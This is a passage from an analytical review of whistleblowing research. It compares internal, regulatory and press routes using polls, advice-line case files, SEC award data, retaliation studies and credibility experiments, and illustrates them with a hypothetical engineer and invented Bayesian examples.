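In Britain, the fall in the last row came mostly from a rise in the share with no opinion, from 13% for people in charge to 23% for family and friends. The share who called the disclosure unacceptable rose only from 16% to 18%. The share who thought it "highly" acceptable also fell, from 56% for exposing a boss to 32% for exposing a friend or relative. The Sydney Morning Herald described the Australian figures as support for "going public", but the British version of the question mentions only revealing inside information, so a respondent could have had a regulator in mind.

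This question varies how close the respondent is to the wrongdoer, whereas the German participants imagined being coworkers of everyone involved. Most poll respondents imagined an organisation they had never entered, and 46% of the British sample did not belong to any organisation.

Finally, people can support the right to go to the press without admiring every employee who uses it. The public may want insiders to have access to journalists because the possibility keeps managers honest, which is close to what KPMG told the Australian parliamentary committee about faster action on internal reports.

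No participant in the studies answered both kinds of question, so this reconciliation remains an interpretation. It suggests that if Ruth went to a newspaper first, many people who defend her right to do so would still ask why she hadn't told anyone else, and her colleagues would probably ask more sharply than strangers. It also suggests that if compliance and the authority had both ignored her, a large majority of poll respondents would accept her going to the newspaper. The polls don't show whether her colleagues would then think well of her.

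### Polls since 2020

The 2012 figures predate Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, which made whistleblowing to the press far more familiar and more divisive. Recent national polling in Australia is regular and well documented, but the pollsters no longer distinguish between reporting routes.

In March 2026 YouGov surveyed 1,502 eligible voters online for the Australia Institute, a think tank. According to the institute's *Polling* (2026), 81% thought that whistleblowers make Australia a better place and 3% a worse one, compared with 75% and 9% in 2021. In the 2026 survey, 87% supported stronger legal protection for whistleblowers and 84% wanted a dedicated whistleblower protection authority. Opinion hardly varied by party.

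The wording helps explain these high numbers. The pollsters defined a whistleblower as someone who reports potential wrongdoing "that isn't already being addressed", which may have led respondents to picture a person acting after others had failed to. Before the question on legal protection, respondents also read that many Australian whistleblowers suffer harassment, suspension or demotion. Support for protection seems to jump from 73% in 2021 to 84% in 2023, but the institute changed the wording between those polls, so the steadier figures since 2023 are safer to compare.

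Support was lower for paying whistleblowers, with 63% in favour of a law to reward those who expose corporate wrongdoing, 16% against and 21% unsure. Some respondents may have hesitated because they suspected selfish motives, but they could equally have worried about cost or false claims.

An earlier poll by the same institute, the Australia Institute's *Polling* (2025), asked 2,009 adults in February 2025 about two real whistleblowers. Richard Boyle had exposed unethical debt collection at the Australian Taxation Office and was facing prosecution, which 77% wanted the government to end. David McBride had exposed alleged war crimes by Australian forces in Afghanistan and been sentenced to nearly six years in prison for breaching secrecy laws, and 68% wanted the government to pardon him.

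Respondents were not told whom either man had informed, so the nine-point difference between the two cases cannot be attributed to the route. It could reflect the army's standing, the conviction or the larger favour that a pardon involves. Respondents were told that official inquiries had confirmed both men's concerns, so the answers describe sympathy for whistleblowers already proved right.

### Which bodies Europeans trust with a complaint

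Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, comes closer to the choice of recipient. In Eurobarometer's *Citizens' attitudes towards corruption in the EU* (2024), interviewers asked whom people would "trust most to deal with" a complaint about a case of corruption, and allowed more than one answer. An undated article in MaltaToday, apparently about a wave before 2026, gives these results:

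| Trusted most with a corruption complaint | EU | Malta |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 61% | 41% |
| Journalists | 13% | 21% |
| Ombudsman | 12% | 25% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 6% | 16% |

Across the EU, people named the police almost five times as often as journalists. This agrees with the British and Australian answers about effective routes, though the gap is wider in the EU. The police are the obvious choice for reporting corruption because it is a crime. They would be a much less obvious choice for reporting a battery that overheats but breaks no rule.

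The ombudsman's 12% suggests that official bodies should not all be treated alike. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, and is in that respect closer to a regulator than the police are, but the ombudsman's figure was no higher than that for journalists. Many people may not know what an ombudsman does. The Anti-Corruption Portal's *Eurobarometer 2026* (2026) reports that only 45% of EU citizens in the 2026 wave knew where to report corruption.

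Maltese respondents were less likely than other Europeans to name the police, and more likely to name every other recipient in the table. People who doubt the police may be turning to others, including journalists. Trust in those others can also change. MaltaToday's *67% of Maltese see corruption in building permits sector, highest in EU* reports that by early 2026 the share of Maltese respondents who named non-governmental organisations had fallen to 12%, the sharpest drop in the EU, and that only 12% named the justice system. Interviewers questioned 518 people in Malta for that survey.

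For most respondents the question was hypothetical. In the 2026 wave, 5% of EU citizens had experienced or witnessed corruption in the past year, and only 21% of those had reported it. In the workplaces Brown surveyed, about seven in ten people who observed wrongdoing spoke up, but the two surveys covered different things. A citizen asked for a bribe at a counter has no manager to tell, and Brown's respondents worked for organisations that were unusually interested in hearing from them.

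### Trust in the recipient and belief in the claim

If people trust officials more than journalists, they might believe a claim more readily when it reaches them through officials. The Eurobarometer answers support the premise that people trust officials more, at least for the police, whom far more people named than journalists.

*National governments or EU institutions* (Dell'Anna, 2026) reports from a survey of 27,000 people that people across the EU tend to trust a government more the more local it is, so trust in a town council and in a national ministry may differ considerably. In the 2026 Eurobarometer data, 59% of EU citizens rated the independence of their country's courts and judges as good and 35% as bad, but 54% thought their government's efforts against corruption were not effective. A regulator is neither a court nor a police force, and the public could trust it more or less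 than either, depending on the country and on whether people have heard of it.

None of these surveys included a question about whether respondents would believe a particular claim more if it were reported to one recipient rather than another, so any conclusion about a route's credibility drawn from these figures is an inference.

People's trust in an authority or in the news media may not show how far they would believe a report made to it. If an authority accepts Ruth's letter, it has not confirmed that the battery overheats, and someone who trusts the authority learns only that it received the letter. That person would have more reason to believe a finding against the company, but a finding would come months later, if at all. A newspaper can print the test logs on the first day, and readers with a low opinion of journalists can still look at the temperatures. A rating of "the news media"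 as a whole would also average over outlets that people trust and outlets they would never open.

Distrust of officials may even have the opposite effect. A reader who thinks the safety authority protects manufacturers could find Ruth more believable because she bypassed it. The regulator's involvement would make the claim less credible to that reader, and a prediction based on the national average trust score would get the direction of the effect wrong.

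## Reports that start inside and move outside

Many poll respondents would accept a press disclosure only after everything else had failed, and records of real cases suggest that most whistleblowers do start inside. People who take a concern outside have usually told a manager first and got nowhere, so the doctor in the German experiments, who calls a newspaper and tells nobody else, is unusual.

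The fullest record of these sequences comes from Public Concern at Work, a British charity that gives free advice to people worried about wrongdoing at work. Its advisers take notes on every call, but the charity doesn't investigate. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) analysed 1,000 of these files. To avoid live cases, they started with calls from December 2010 and worked backwards to August 2009.

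For each of the first four times a caller had raised the concern, the researchers coded whom the caller told, how management treated the caller and what happened about the wrongdoing. Two researchers separately coded the same 90 files and discussed their differences until they had none in a final batch of ten. In 132 files the caller had intended to speak up but had not done so, which left 868 people who had told somebody.

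### Whom the callers told

| Recipient | First attempt (868 people) | Second attempt (484) | Third attempt (142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 52% | 14% | 4% |
| Higher management | 22% | 33% | 16% |
| Audit, compliance or hotline | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| Formal grievance procedure | 4% | 14% | 25% |
| Regulator | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| Other outside body, such as the police or a charity | 2% | 11% | 13% |
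| Media | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2% |

The remaining callers mostly told the wrongdoer or a trade union. About 90% of first reports were internal. The share of reports made externally rose from 9% at the first attempt to 24% at the second, 36% at the third, and half among the 22 people who tried a fourth time.

The internal whistleblower in the German experiments goes to a compliance department, but very few callers started there. Among skilled workers, which included engineers, 64% told their line manager first and 2% used a channel such as compliance. If Ruth behaved like most of them, her manager would hear about the overheating battery from her before compliance did. A promise of confidentiality from compliance would then do little to protect her, because her manager could guess who had made the report.

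By the paper's own counts, callers usually seem to have made fewer internal attempts before an external one than the two or three given in its summary. Of the 252 reports that the researchers classed as external, 190 were the caller's first or second attempt, so at most one internal report came before them. The most common path was to speak once with a line manager and then go to a regulator.

The file gives good evidence that regulatory reports tend to follow internal ones. In 93 cases the last recipient was a regulator, and all but 18 of those callers had made an earlier report. The file contains much less evidence about the press. Journalists received about 11 of the 1,516 reports, and about four of those 11 were the caller's first attempt. The charity's advice may have kept the number of press reports down, since its advisers help callers stay within the law's protection, and the law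 attaches the most conditions to press disclosures.

### When the reports led to action

The researchers sorted the results of each report into four groups: nothing happened, an investigation began but the caller expected little of it, an investigation began and the caller had confidence in it, or the wrongdoing stopped. They counted the last two as positive.

| Recipient | Positive after first attempt | Positive after second attempt |
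|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% of 349 | 14% of 50 |
| Higher management | 20% of 153 | 13% of 113 |
| Audit, compliance or hotline | 38% of 21 | 31% of 26 |
| Regulator | 53% of 19 | 59% of 32 |
| Other outside body | 64% of 14 | 53% of 32 |
| Media | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

Reports to outside bodies had positive results far more often than reports to managers, but a positive result rarely meant that the wrongdoing had stopped. Over the first three attempts, callers said that it had stopped after 2 of 69 reports to regulators and 5 of 57 reports to other outside bodies. The other positive results were investigations that the caller trusted, some of which may have succeeded after the caller stopped ringing.

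The figures for regulators rise with each attempt, from 10 people out of 19 to 12 out of 18 (67%) at the third, but chance could easily produce that rise. Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that regulators are less likely to neglect a concern that someone else has already heard. If they are right, that would be a strong practical reason for Ruth to tell her company first.

A bigger problem is that everyone in the file had sought advice. If a line manager fixes the problem and thanks the employee, the employee has no reason to call a charity. Most callers first rang after one or two attempts, mostly internal, so the file collects internal reports that had already failed. The 11% success rate for line managers must therefore be too low for British workplaces in general. The success rate for regulators is less distorted, because some callers went to a regulator after first ringing the charity,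 so the advisers could record successes as well as failures.

The researchers acknowledge the bias towards failure. They also could not check whether callers were right about the wrongdoing, and they did not code how serious it was. Callers may have taken their more serious or better documented concerns to regulators, giving regulators more to act on. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite three earlier field studies of US federal employees and North American auditors that found no significant difference in effectiveness between internal and external whistleblowing.

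The finding about the order in which people report is more reliable, because it also appears in surveys that did not depend on people calling for help. According to the same paper, two surveys of Australian public servants found that 97% of whistleblowing starts inside the organisation and 90% stays there.

### The three-quarters figure from the SEC

Commentators also often say that three quarters of the people who receive whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, had first reported inside their company. This statistic comes from people whose reports succeeded. The SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information contributes to a case with sanctions above $1 million.

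The number comes from the SEC's annual report for fiscal year 2021, but it covers a smaller group. The SEC (2022) made awards to 108 people that year, about 60% of them current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. According to Constantine Cannon's *SEC Whistleblower Program Reports Stunning 2021 Results*, more than 75% of those insiders had first raised their concerns internally. The law firm Jackson Lewis, which describes the same sentence more fully, includes in the 75% insiders who had told nobody but knew that the company was already aware of the violations.

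Three quarters of 60% is 45%, so the figure describes somewhat under half of all recipients. Limiting it to insiders is reasonable, since an outside investor who spots a fraud has no manager to tell. What matters for someone in Ruth's position is that at least three in four successful insiders had either reported internally or known that the company was already aware of the problem.

The SEC reported that seven of the eight award recipients in the 2019 fiscal year had taken their concerns to the company, so the result for 2021 was not an outlier. The figure is hard to update, though. Platt (2023) points out in *Going Dark(er)* that every annual report since 2014 had included the share of insiders who reported internally first, until the SEC dropped it without explanation from the report for 2022.

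These award recipients are also a selected group, but they are selected in the opposite direction from the advice line's, because the SEC pays only when a case succeeds. Internal reports usually come first in both groups, which is reassuring. However, the SEC may increase an award if the whistleblower used the company's own channels, so people who hope for money have a reason to use them that Ruth would lack. The figure also covers only reports to a regulator, not reports to journalists.

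In October 2020 the SEC announced a $114 million award, then the largest in the history of its whistleblower programme, to someone who had repeatedly reported concerns internally before alerting the SEC and another agency. Both agencies opened investigations. The whistleblower suffered what the SEC called "serious personal and professional hardships".

### Who goes to the media

Callahan and Dworkin (1994), in *Who blows the whistle to the media, and why*, compared whistleblowers who had told journalists with those who had not, using two sets of data on US federal employees. One was a 1980 government survey sent to 13,000 people in fifteen agencies, in which 25 respondents had gone to the media and 1,047 had reported only elsewhere. The other was a study by James Perry of Indiana University, who had found his media whistleblowers by searching news stories and an activist's records.

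The researchers expected press sources to be junior employees with little influence, but the evidence was mixed. In the government survey, press sources were somewhat less likely to supervise others, whereas in Perry's data they more often held positions critical to the organisation's work.

Media whistleblowers differed more clearly from others in the wrongdoing they reported. In Perry's study, they were much more likely to report wrongdoing that was frequent or involved more than $100,000, and they more often implicated the people who ran the organisation. In the government survey, 96% of media whistleblowers did not trust officials above their supervisor not to punish them, compared with nearly 80% of other whistleblowers.

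Failed internal reports also seem to matter. Among people who had told someone in their immediate work group, nearly 95% of the media whistleblowers said the problem was unresolved or only partly resolved, compared with 81% of the others. The survey did not record the order of the reports, so some people may have spoken to a journalist before their supervisor. A gap that large would also arise by chance about one time in ten.

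The evidence has other weaknesses. Twenty-five people is a small group, and Callahan and Dworkin tested so many survey questions that a few differences would look significant by chance. Perry's method is biased because newspapers are more likely to report a large fraud at the top than a small one lower down. Respondents may also have feared punishment because of what had already happened to them.

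Callahan and Dworkin argued that the law should stop disfavouring people who go to the press, because nothing in the data suggested that their claims were weaker or their intentions worse. The point about claims is reasonable as far as it goes, but the tests concerned circumstances and barely touched on motives. The surveys don't support the German readers' suspicion that a press source cares less about principle, but they can't refute it either. They suggest another explanation for going to the press, which is that powerful people were involved and the official channels looked useless or dangerous.

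### Retaliation by route

Advisers at the British charity noted a response from management in 331 of the 868 files after the first report. In those files, 29% of callers had lost their jobs, compared with 37% after a second report and 44% after a third. Demotion, suspension and other formal punishments also became more common, while informal treatment such as ostracism and closer monitoring fell from 20% to 7%.

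These percentages exaggerate the risk, because a caller is more likely to mention a dismissal than a manager's indifference. If the files with no recorded response contain no dismissals, the shares for all callers at each stage are about 11%, 16% and 18%. The share still rises, but this does not show that a second report provokes harsher treatment than a first, because someone whose manager merely brushes the concern aside may give up and drop out of the later figures.

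Retaliation can also make people persist. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe interviews by Rothschild and Miethe (1999) with more than 200 American whistleblowers, most of whom had not set out to defy anyone. They told their line manager and then senior management, expecting each to correct the problem. They considered going outside only after both had failed, and management's attempts to discredit or punish them turned many into determined opponents.

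This makes comparisons between routes easy to misread. A 2005 study by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, also discussed in the paper, found that external whistleblowing is associated with more retaliation, and Smith (2014) found the same. But the cases that go outside are often more serious and already in conflict, and either fact alone could produce the pattern, so these findings don't show that Ruth would lose her job because of the letter to the authority.

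An invented example shows how. Suppose 100 whistleblowers have a mild dispute with their employer and 100 have a bitter one. Employers sack 10% of the first group and 50% of the second, whichever route they take. Ten people from the mild disputes go outside, and so do 60 from the bitter ones:

- Outside: 70 people, of whom 1 + 30 = 31 lose their jobs, or 44%.
- Inside only: 130 people, of whom 9 + 20 = 29 lose their jobs, or 22%.

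The rate is twice as high among people who reported outside their organization, although the route made no difference to anyone. A researcher would have to compare people in equally bitter disputes to find out whether the route made a difference.

Surveys can also mislead when they leave out the order of events. If a company sacks Ruth for her report to compliance and she then calls a newspaper, a survey without dates will list her as a press source who suffered retaliation. Smith argues that by the time someone makes a late external report, the internal process has already gone badly wrong, and the later punishment may continue the earlier one. Smith thinks that people who go outside at the very start may suffer for a different reason, because they bypassed the proper channels. If so, the route itself would be a cause of the retaliation, at least for them.

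The advice-line data allow a slightly better comparison because they record the stage each person had reached. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found no convincing difference in treatment between people who told a regulator and people who told anyone else. Callers who went to another outside body, such as a professional association, at their third attempt were dismissed or formally punished less often than other callers. Fewer than 60 files had data for that stage, and the researchers could not explain the result. It is therefore weak evidence that going outside protects anyone, though it does count against the assumption that going outside always makes things worse.

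Outside attention might plausibly protect a whistleblower, because an employer that sacks her risks further bad publicity. Callahan and Dworkin thought that some people choose the media partly for this reason. If they are right, a simple comparison could hide a benefit, because the people protected would be those who were in the most danger to begin with.

Dworkin and Baucus (1998) examined 33 legal cases and found that employers tended to sack internal whistleblowers immediately and external ones after a delay. Everyone in those cases had lost a job, so the cases can show differences in timing but not which route carries the greater risk.

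### Six named cases from technology companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed the cases of six people who spoke publicly about AI or large technology companies. It reports that all six tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed in every case.

The six had very different experiences. Jack Poulson spent about a month inside Google asking for explanations of a censored search engine for China, then resigned and campaigned against it. Shane Jones took his concerns about violent and sexual pictures from Microsoft's image generator to a US regulator and the Senate. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, where he faced surveillance and sanctions. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but is still out of work. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents. Google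 executives stopped Timnit Gebru from publishing her research on AI risks. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left.

The cases grouped here as "internal first" differ widely. Poulson's month of questions is close to Ruth's visit to compliance, while Gebru's case began as a dispute over whether she could publish a paper. Six cases are also too few to estimate how often such people start inside. If 70% did, there would still be about a 12% chance that all six people in a random sample had.

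The sample was not random either. Using public sources, AIWI looked at more than 70 cases and published 22, the six named cases and 16 anonymous ones. It asked the individuals for comments but did not contact the companies. Successful internal reports rarely become public, and famous cases are more likely to be ones that led to change. The claim that every company changed therefore describes only these six cases and is a poor guide to Ruth's chances.

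AIWI is also an advocate. Its *Call on AI Companies* urges the companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, and the argument for doing so is stronger if insiders try internal channels first. It also cites the SEC figure as three quarters of all award recipients, omitting that the figure covers only insiders. This is a reason to check AIWI's summaries, though the individual histories are based on public records.

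The 16 anonymous cases, in which insiders spoke to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, may not fit the pattern. AIWI attributes them to internal channels that did not exist for the concern, were inadequate or were part of the problem. That is a reason not to use those channels, but it doesn't establish how many of these people reported inside first.

### How to test whether trying inside first helps

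All this evidence concerns what whistleblowers do and what happens to them. It doesn't show whether colleagues think better of a press source who tried reporting inside first, and none of the experiments described so far varies whether the source did. The closest study, Mansbach and Bachner (2010), cited by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, asked Israeli nurses how willing they would be to raise a concern about patients with the wrongdoer, then an ethics committee, a professional body and finally the press. Their willingness fell at each step. But the nurses predicted their own behaviour and did not judge anyone else's.

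The hospital story could be adapted to test whether reporting internally first changes how readers judge Dr Bauer. Some readers would learn that he went straight to the newspaper, and others that he told compliance, heard nothing for three months and then called the newspaper. In the original experiment, readers gave him an average character rating of 2.83 for going to the newspaper and 3.87 for going to the authorities. If they rated him lower mainly because he skipped the internal step, his newspaper rating should rise most of the way towards 3.87 when he tells compliance first. If they object to involving journalists at all, it should stay near 2.83.

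A compliance department that ignores fraud makes the hospital look worse, which could improve Dr Bauer's rating even if readers gave him no credit for reporting internally first. The experiment would need another version in which compliance ignores a different doctor's report and Dr Bauer, knowing this, goes directly to the newspaper. The hospital's failure would then be the same in both versions, so any difference in the ratings would come from his own attempt to report internally.

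## Experiments on whether a whistleblower's claim is believed

The German experiments measured what people thought of Dr Bauer, not whether they believed him. Other experiments have measured belief directly, mostly by asking people whose job is to handle reports how credible an allegation seems. These experiments vary features that tend to come with a route, such as whether the recipient knows the whistleblower's name and how much the whistleblower risks by speaking, but none compares all three routes.

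Norman, Rose and colleagues (2021) came closest to comparing routes, in two experiments with corporate directors. The directors rated an employee's anonymous allegation on social media as credible and relevant as one sent through the company's own whistleblowing channel. But when further allegations supported the first one, directors raised their credibility ratings and the resources for investigation by more if the allegations had come in internally.

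On this evidence, Ruth's directors would believe an unsigned battery warning about equally whether she posted it online or sent it to compliance, but a second engineer's report would help her more inside the company. This may be because directors suspect that one person is behind several online posts, though that is a guess. This result is weak evidence about newspapers, because nobody checks a social media post before it appears. Directors also have more reason than the public to prefer the company's own channel.

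### What anonymity does to credibility

Both allegations in that experiment were anonymous, which may have made them somewhat less credible. This matters in practice in the United States, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to give employees a way to report anonymously. According to the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), this requirement has had unintended consequences.

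The release describes an experiment by Hunton and Rose (2011), in which 83 experienced audit committee members assessed an allegation that executives had falsified financial reports. They considered it less credible, and assigned fewer resources to investigating it, when it arrived anonymously and also when it threatened their own reputation. If the person who reads Ruth's internal report also approved the battery, they have a reason to doubt her that an outside official may not have.

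In *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, Young (2015) tested whether a conversation could reduce the penalty for anonymity. He recruited 301 people, mainly through associations of compliance officers, auditors and fraud examiners. Each played an outside consultant to Vitrum, a fictional maker of coated glass, and read messages between an investigator and an accountant at the firm. The accountant reported that the chief executive wanted to backdate invoices so that about $2 million of 2015 sales would count towards 2014. The accountant was named as Bob Jenkins for about half the participants and was anonymous for the rest.

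Young also varied the conversation. The accountant gave all the details at first or only half of them, and then either answered the investigator's request for more or ignored it. Participants rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100:

| What the accountant sent | Named | Anonymous | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the details, then no reply | 78.31 | 72.74 | 5.57 |
| All the details, then a reply with nothing new | 77.50 | 78.50 | −1.00 |
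| Half the details, then the other half | 80.97 | 73.79 | 7.18 |
| Half the details, then a reply with nothing new | 76.87 | 71.85 | 5.02 |
| Half the details, then no reply | 80.52 | 64.67 | 15.85 |

The average gap is 6.5 points, or a *d* of about 0.40. Young reports it as more than 32 percentage points, but that is the sum of the five gaps. Almost half of the sum comes from the last row, where the accountant gave half the details and then went silent. Going silent did not visibly hurt Bob Jenkins, perhaps because an investigator who knows a person's name can find them.

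Young concluded that two-way communication can make anonymous whistleblowers as credible as named ones. He compared the anonymous accountant who supplied the missing half, who scored 73.8, with named accountants who sent a single message, who averaged 79.4. The 5.6-point difference is nearly as large as the average penalty for anonymity. Young treated it as no difference because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time, above the usual 5% limit. But only 34 people read the anonymous version, and the data are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 13 points for the anonymous accountant to an advantage of about 1.

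The published version, *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020), is worded more carefully. It reports that the credibility of anonymous and named whistleblowers was "not statistically different" with two-way communication. The experiment did not detect a gap, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

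The rows that begin with half the details give a fairer idea of what conversation can do. When the accountant supplied the other half instead of going silent, the anonymous report gained about 9 points and the named report gained almost nothing, so the gap between them fell from 16 points to 7. Conversation may have halved the penalty for an incomplete anonymous report, although the fall could also be due to chance. If Ruth reports anonymously, she would do well to use a channel that lets her answer questions, and to answer any she receives.

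Young's participants rated the anonymous reports as less credible but gave them almost as much money as the named reports, about $60,400 compared with $60,900 from a budget of $100,000. Hunton and Rose had found a difference in the resources given to the two kinds of report. Young suggests that his participants may have thought backdated invoices were worth investigating no matter who reported them, or expected an anonymous report to take more work.

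Anonymity also differs from confidentiality, in which a few people know who the whistleblower is and keep it from everyone else. Ruth could give a reporter her name and still appear in the newspaper as an unnamed engineer. The reporter could then confirm that she works in the test lab and ask about the missed promotion, while readers would have to rely on the reporter's judgement. *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?*, a chapter on state secrecy, argues that officials who disclose classified information must identify themselves publicly so that the public can assess their view of what counts as wrongdoing.

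### Why a costly disclosure can be more believable

A whistleblower who gives her name also risks more, and her willingness to take that risk can be evidence that she believes what she says. If Ruth is confident in her test logs, she can expect an investigation to prove her right, and she may think that preventing fires is worth losing her job. An engineer who suspects that a faulty sensor produced the readings has less to hope for from an investigation and would probably not risk as much. Economists call this way of showing sincerity costly signalling.

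Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference. It combines the observer's starting estimate, called the prior, with how often people with sound and unsound concerns take a given route:

P(sound, given the route) = (prior × rate among sound) / (prior × rate among sound + (1 − prior) × rate among the rest)

In an invented example, 1,000 employees have safety concerns and 300 of the concerns are sound, so the prior probability that a concern is sound is 30%. Sending an unsigned note to compliance carries little risk, and 50% of the employees with sound concerns would do it, as would 40% of the rest. Going to a newspaper under one's own name is much riskier, and 20% of those with sound concerns would do it, as would 4% of the rest.

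| | Cheap route | Costly route |
|---|---|---|
| Sound concerns raised | 150 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Other concerns raised | 280 of 700 | 28 of 700 |
| Share of raised concerns that are sound | 150 / 430 = 35% | 60 / 88 = 68% |

Use of the low-risk route raises the observer's estimate that a concern is sound only from 30% to 35%, because people with weak concerns use it almost as readily as people with sound ones. Going to the newspaper more than doubles the estimate. The change depends on the ratio between the rates at which the two groups use a route, and the harm whistleblowers suffer matters only through its effect on that ratio. If 20% of people with sound concerns and 16% of people with weak ones went to the newspaper, the ratio would be 1.25, the same as for the low-risk route, and the estimate would again be 35% however much everyone had suffered.

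The same deterrent also keeps most people with sound concerns away from the newspaper. In the example, 240 of the 300 would not go to it, so the public would hear fewer warnings but could put more trust in each. The public would learn very little from a person's silence, because 26% of the 912 people who stay away from the newspaper have a sound concern, only slightly below the 30% in the whole group.

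### A planned test with national security whistleblowers

Joseph (2018), in *National Security Whistleblowing*, designed a survey experiment to test whether the American public reasons in this way. He planned to recruit 300 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divide them equally among three texts. One text emphasised punishment, warning that leakers can face life in prison and describing two officials sentenced to 12 years and three and a half years. Another emphasised how hard leakers are to prosecute, citing Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Drake, whose cases collapsed. The control text gave historical examples without saying what happened to the whistleblowers.

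Participants would then estimate what percentage of whistleblowers who come forward are telling the truth. Joseph predicted that those who had read about harsh punishment would give higher estimates. (The inequality in his registration is reversed, but his wording and theory make the prediction clear.) He also predicted that these readers would be more likely to think abuses go unreported, which corresponds to the 240 silent people in the invented example.

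Two further questions would have tested the reasoning itself. Participants would say whether people who come forward with false but plausible claims end up better or worse off, and then answer the same question about people with true claims. Punishment makes a disclosure more believable only if observers think it deters people with false claims more than people with true ones.

The registration, dated December 2018, contains no results. Nine months later, in *National Security Whistleblower Reform is a Sticky Wicket*, Joseph, Poznansky and Spaniel (2019) argued from the same theory and from the history of failed reforms, but reported no survey figures. The registration therefore provides a precise prediction, but no evidence, that the public trusts a whistleblower more for facing prison.

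The design also had a weakness that could have hidden a real effect. The text about weak punishment described Ellsberg as blowing the whistle on a president's secret motives and Drake on waste at a spy agency. The text about harsh punishment described two officials only as leaking secrets, one of them to a lobbying group. Readers might have trusted whistleblowers more after the first text because its examples were more admirable, which would have worked against Joseph's prediction. With 100 people per text, the experiment was also likely to detect a difference only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

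Joseph and colleagues use the theory to explain why American law protects national security whistleblowers so little. If investigators can check a claim, the law can protect people who speak up and reward those who turn out to be right. If secrecy prevents checking, protection would also encourage people with false claims to speak up, and the public could not tell their claims from true ones. On this argument, legal protection can make whistleblowers less credible, because speaking up is weaker evidence that a claim is true when it is safer to do. But the argument assumes that nobody can check the claim. A regulator can test Ruth's claim by charging the battery in a warm room, so the public would lose little by protecting her.

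### What a sacrifice cannot prove

Making a personal sacrifice to report a concern shows only that a person is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. Suppose that, of the 700 people with unsound concerns, 600 honestly believe they are right and 100 are making their concerns up. If the 600 are as confident as the people with sound concerns, 20% of them will also go to the newspaper, while none of the 100 will. The newspaper then hears from 60 people who are right and 120 who are mistaken. An observer could be certain that all of them were sincere, but the chance that a given concern was sound would have risen only from 30% to 33%.

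In practice the effect should lie between 33% and 68%, because some people with weak evidence know that it is weak. It will be closer to 33% where the facts are hard to interpret and experts disagree, because confidence is then less closely related to being right.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019) also separates sincerity from accuracy. The post describes firsthand information as presumably more accurate, but secondhand reports as less likely to be self-serving. For example, a colleague who reports what Ruth told him may have no grudge, but he hasn't seen the logs. The post quotes someone who handles reports and takes a secondhand one as a sign of a real problem, because people do not submit "petty or selfish" accounts of that kind.

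The prospect of a book deal or sudden fame can lead some people with weak concerns to go public despite the risk of punishment. If the share of people with unsound concerns who go to the newspaper rises from 4% to 12% in the first example, the newspaper hears 84 unsound concerns alongside the 60 sound ones, and the estimated chance that a given concern is sound drops from 68% to 42%. Joseph likewise predicted that punishment would raise trust most among people who think whistleblowers gain little from public attention.

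Observers must also know what the whistleblower stands to lose and interpret it as the theory assumes. Joseph's design relied on the public knowing little about what happens to leakers. The equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI can persuade only people who have heard about it, and some of them may see a sacrifice as a sign of bitterness or poor judgement. The German readers, for instance, did not treat Dr Bauer's call to a newspaper as proof of good intentions, although a doctor has safer options.

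### Political loyalty and trust in the source

Readers may also be more likely to believe someone they think is on their side. *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure* describes an online experiment with four versions of one news story, in which the source was either a whistleblower or an official source, and either a man or a woman. In the preliminary findings, conservatives trusted the whistleblower more than the official, while liberals trusted the official more. Participants also found women more trustworthy than men in nearly all conditions.

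If that result holds, an average across all readers could show no difference between the two sources even though most readers clearly preferred one. The preference may also depend on who is in government, because an official source usually speaks for an institution that one party controls at the time. A single story cannot settle this, and the researchers describe the study as work in progress. They also measured trust in the source, not belief in the claim.

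Both sources appeared in the news, so the experiment did not vary the route. It suggests how Ruth's dispute might look once it is public, with her account in one paragraph and the company's denial in the next. A battery fault would probably divide readers by party less than a story about the government would.

### Checking by a regulator or a newsroom

A recipient who checks a claim can make it more believable, even if disclosing it was easy and safe for the whistleblower. Suppose the 430 people who sent unsigned notes in the first example had sent them to a newspaper instead. Its reporters check every note, and its editors print 80% of the sound concerns and 20% of the others. Readers would see 120 sound stories and 56 unsound ones, so 68% of the stories would be sound.

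That is the same percentage as the riskier route produced, but the public now hears 120 sound warnings instead of 60, and nobody has to lose a job to be believed. The two effects can also combine. If editors applied the same check to the 88 people who went public under their own names, about 90% of the printed stories would be sound. If the editors printed everything they received, publication would not make a claim more credible, and the estimate for the safer route would stay at 35%.

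Readers do not know a newspaper's real error rates, so the gain depends on what they think those rates are. Joseph planned to ask participants how often the media rush to publish national security stories before being confident in them. He expected the threat of punishment to matter most to people who think this happens often, because they cannot rely on the newsroom to filter out false claims.

A reporter can examine Ruth's logs, look for a second engineer and ask the company for its side. A regulator can also demand records that Ruth never had and test the product. Documents help both because they reduce the need to trust the person who supplied them. PEER's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* (2021), an American guide for public employees, recommends "Delivering the Message, Not the Messenger". The methods it suggests include working with advocacy groups and requesting agency documents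 under freedom-of-information law. If the product-safety authority already holds test results for Ruth's battery, such a request could obtain them without using her name.

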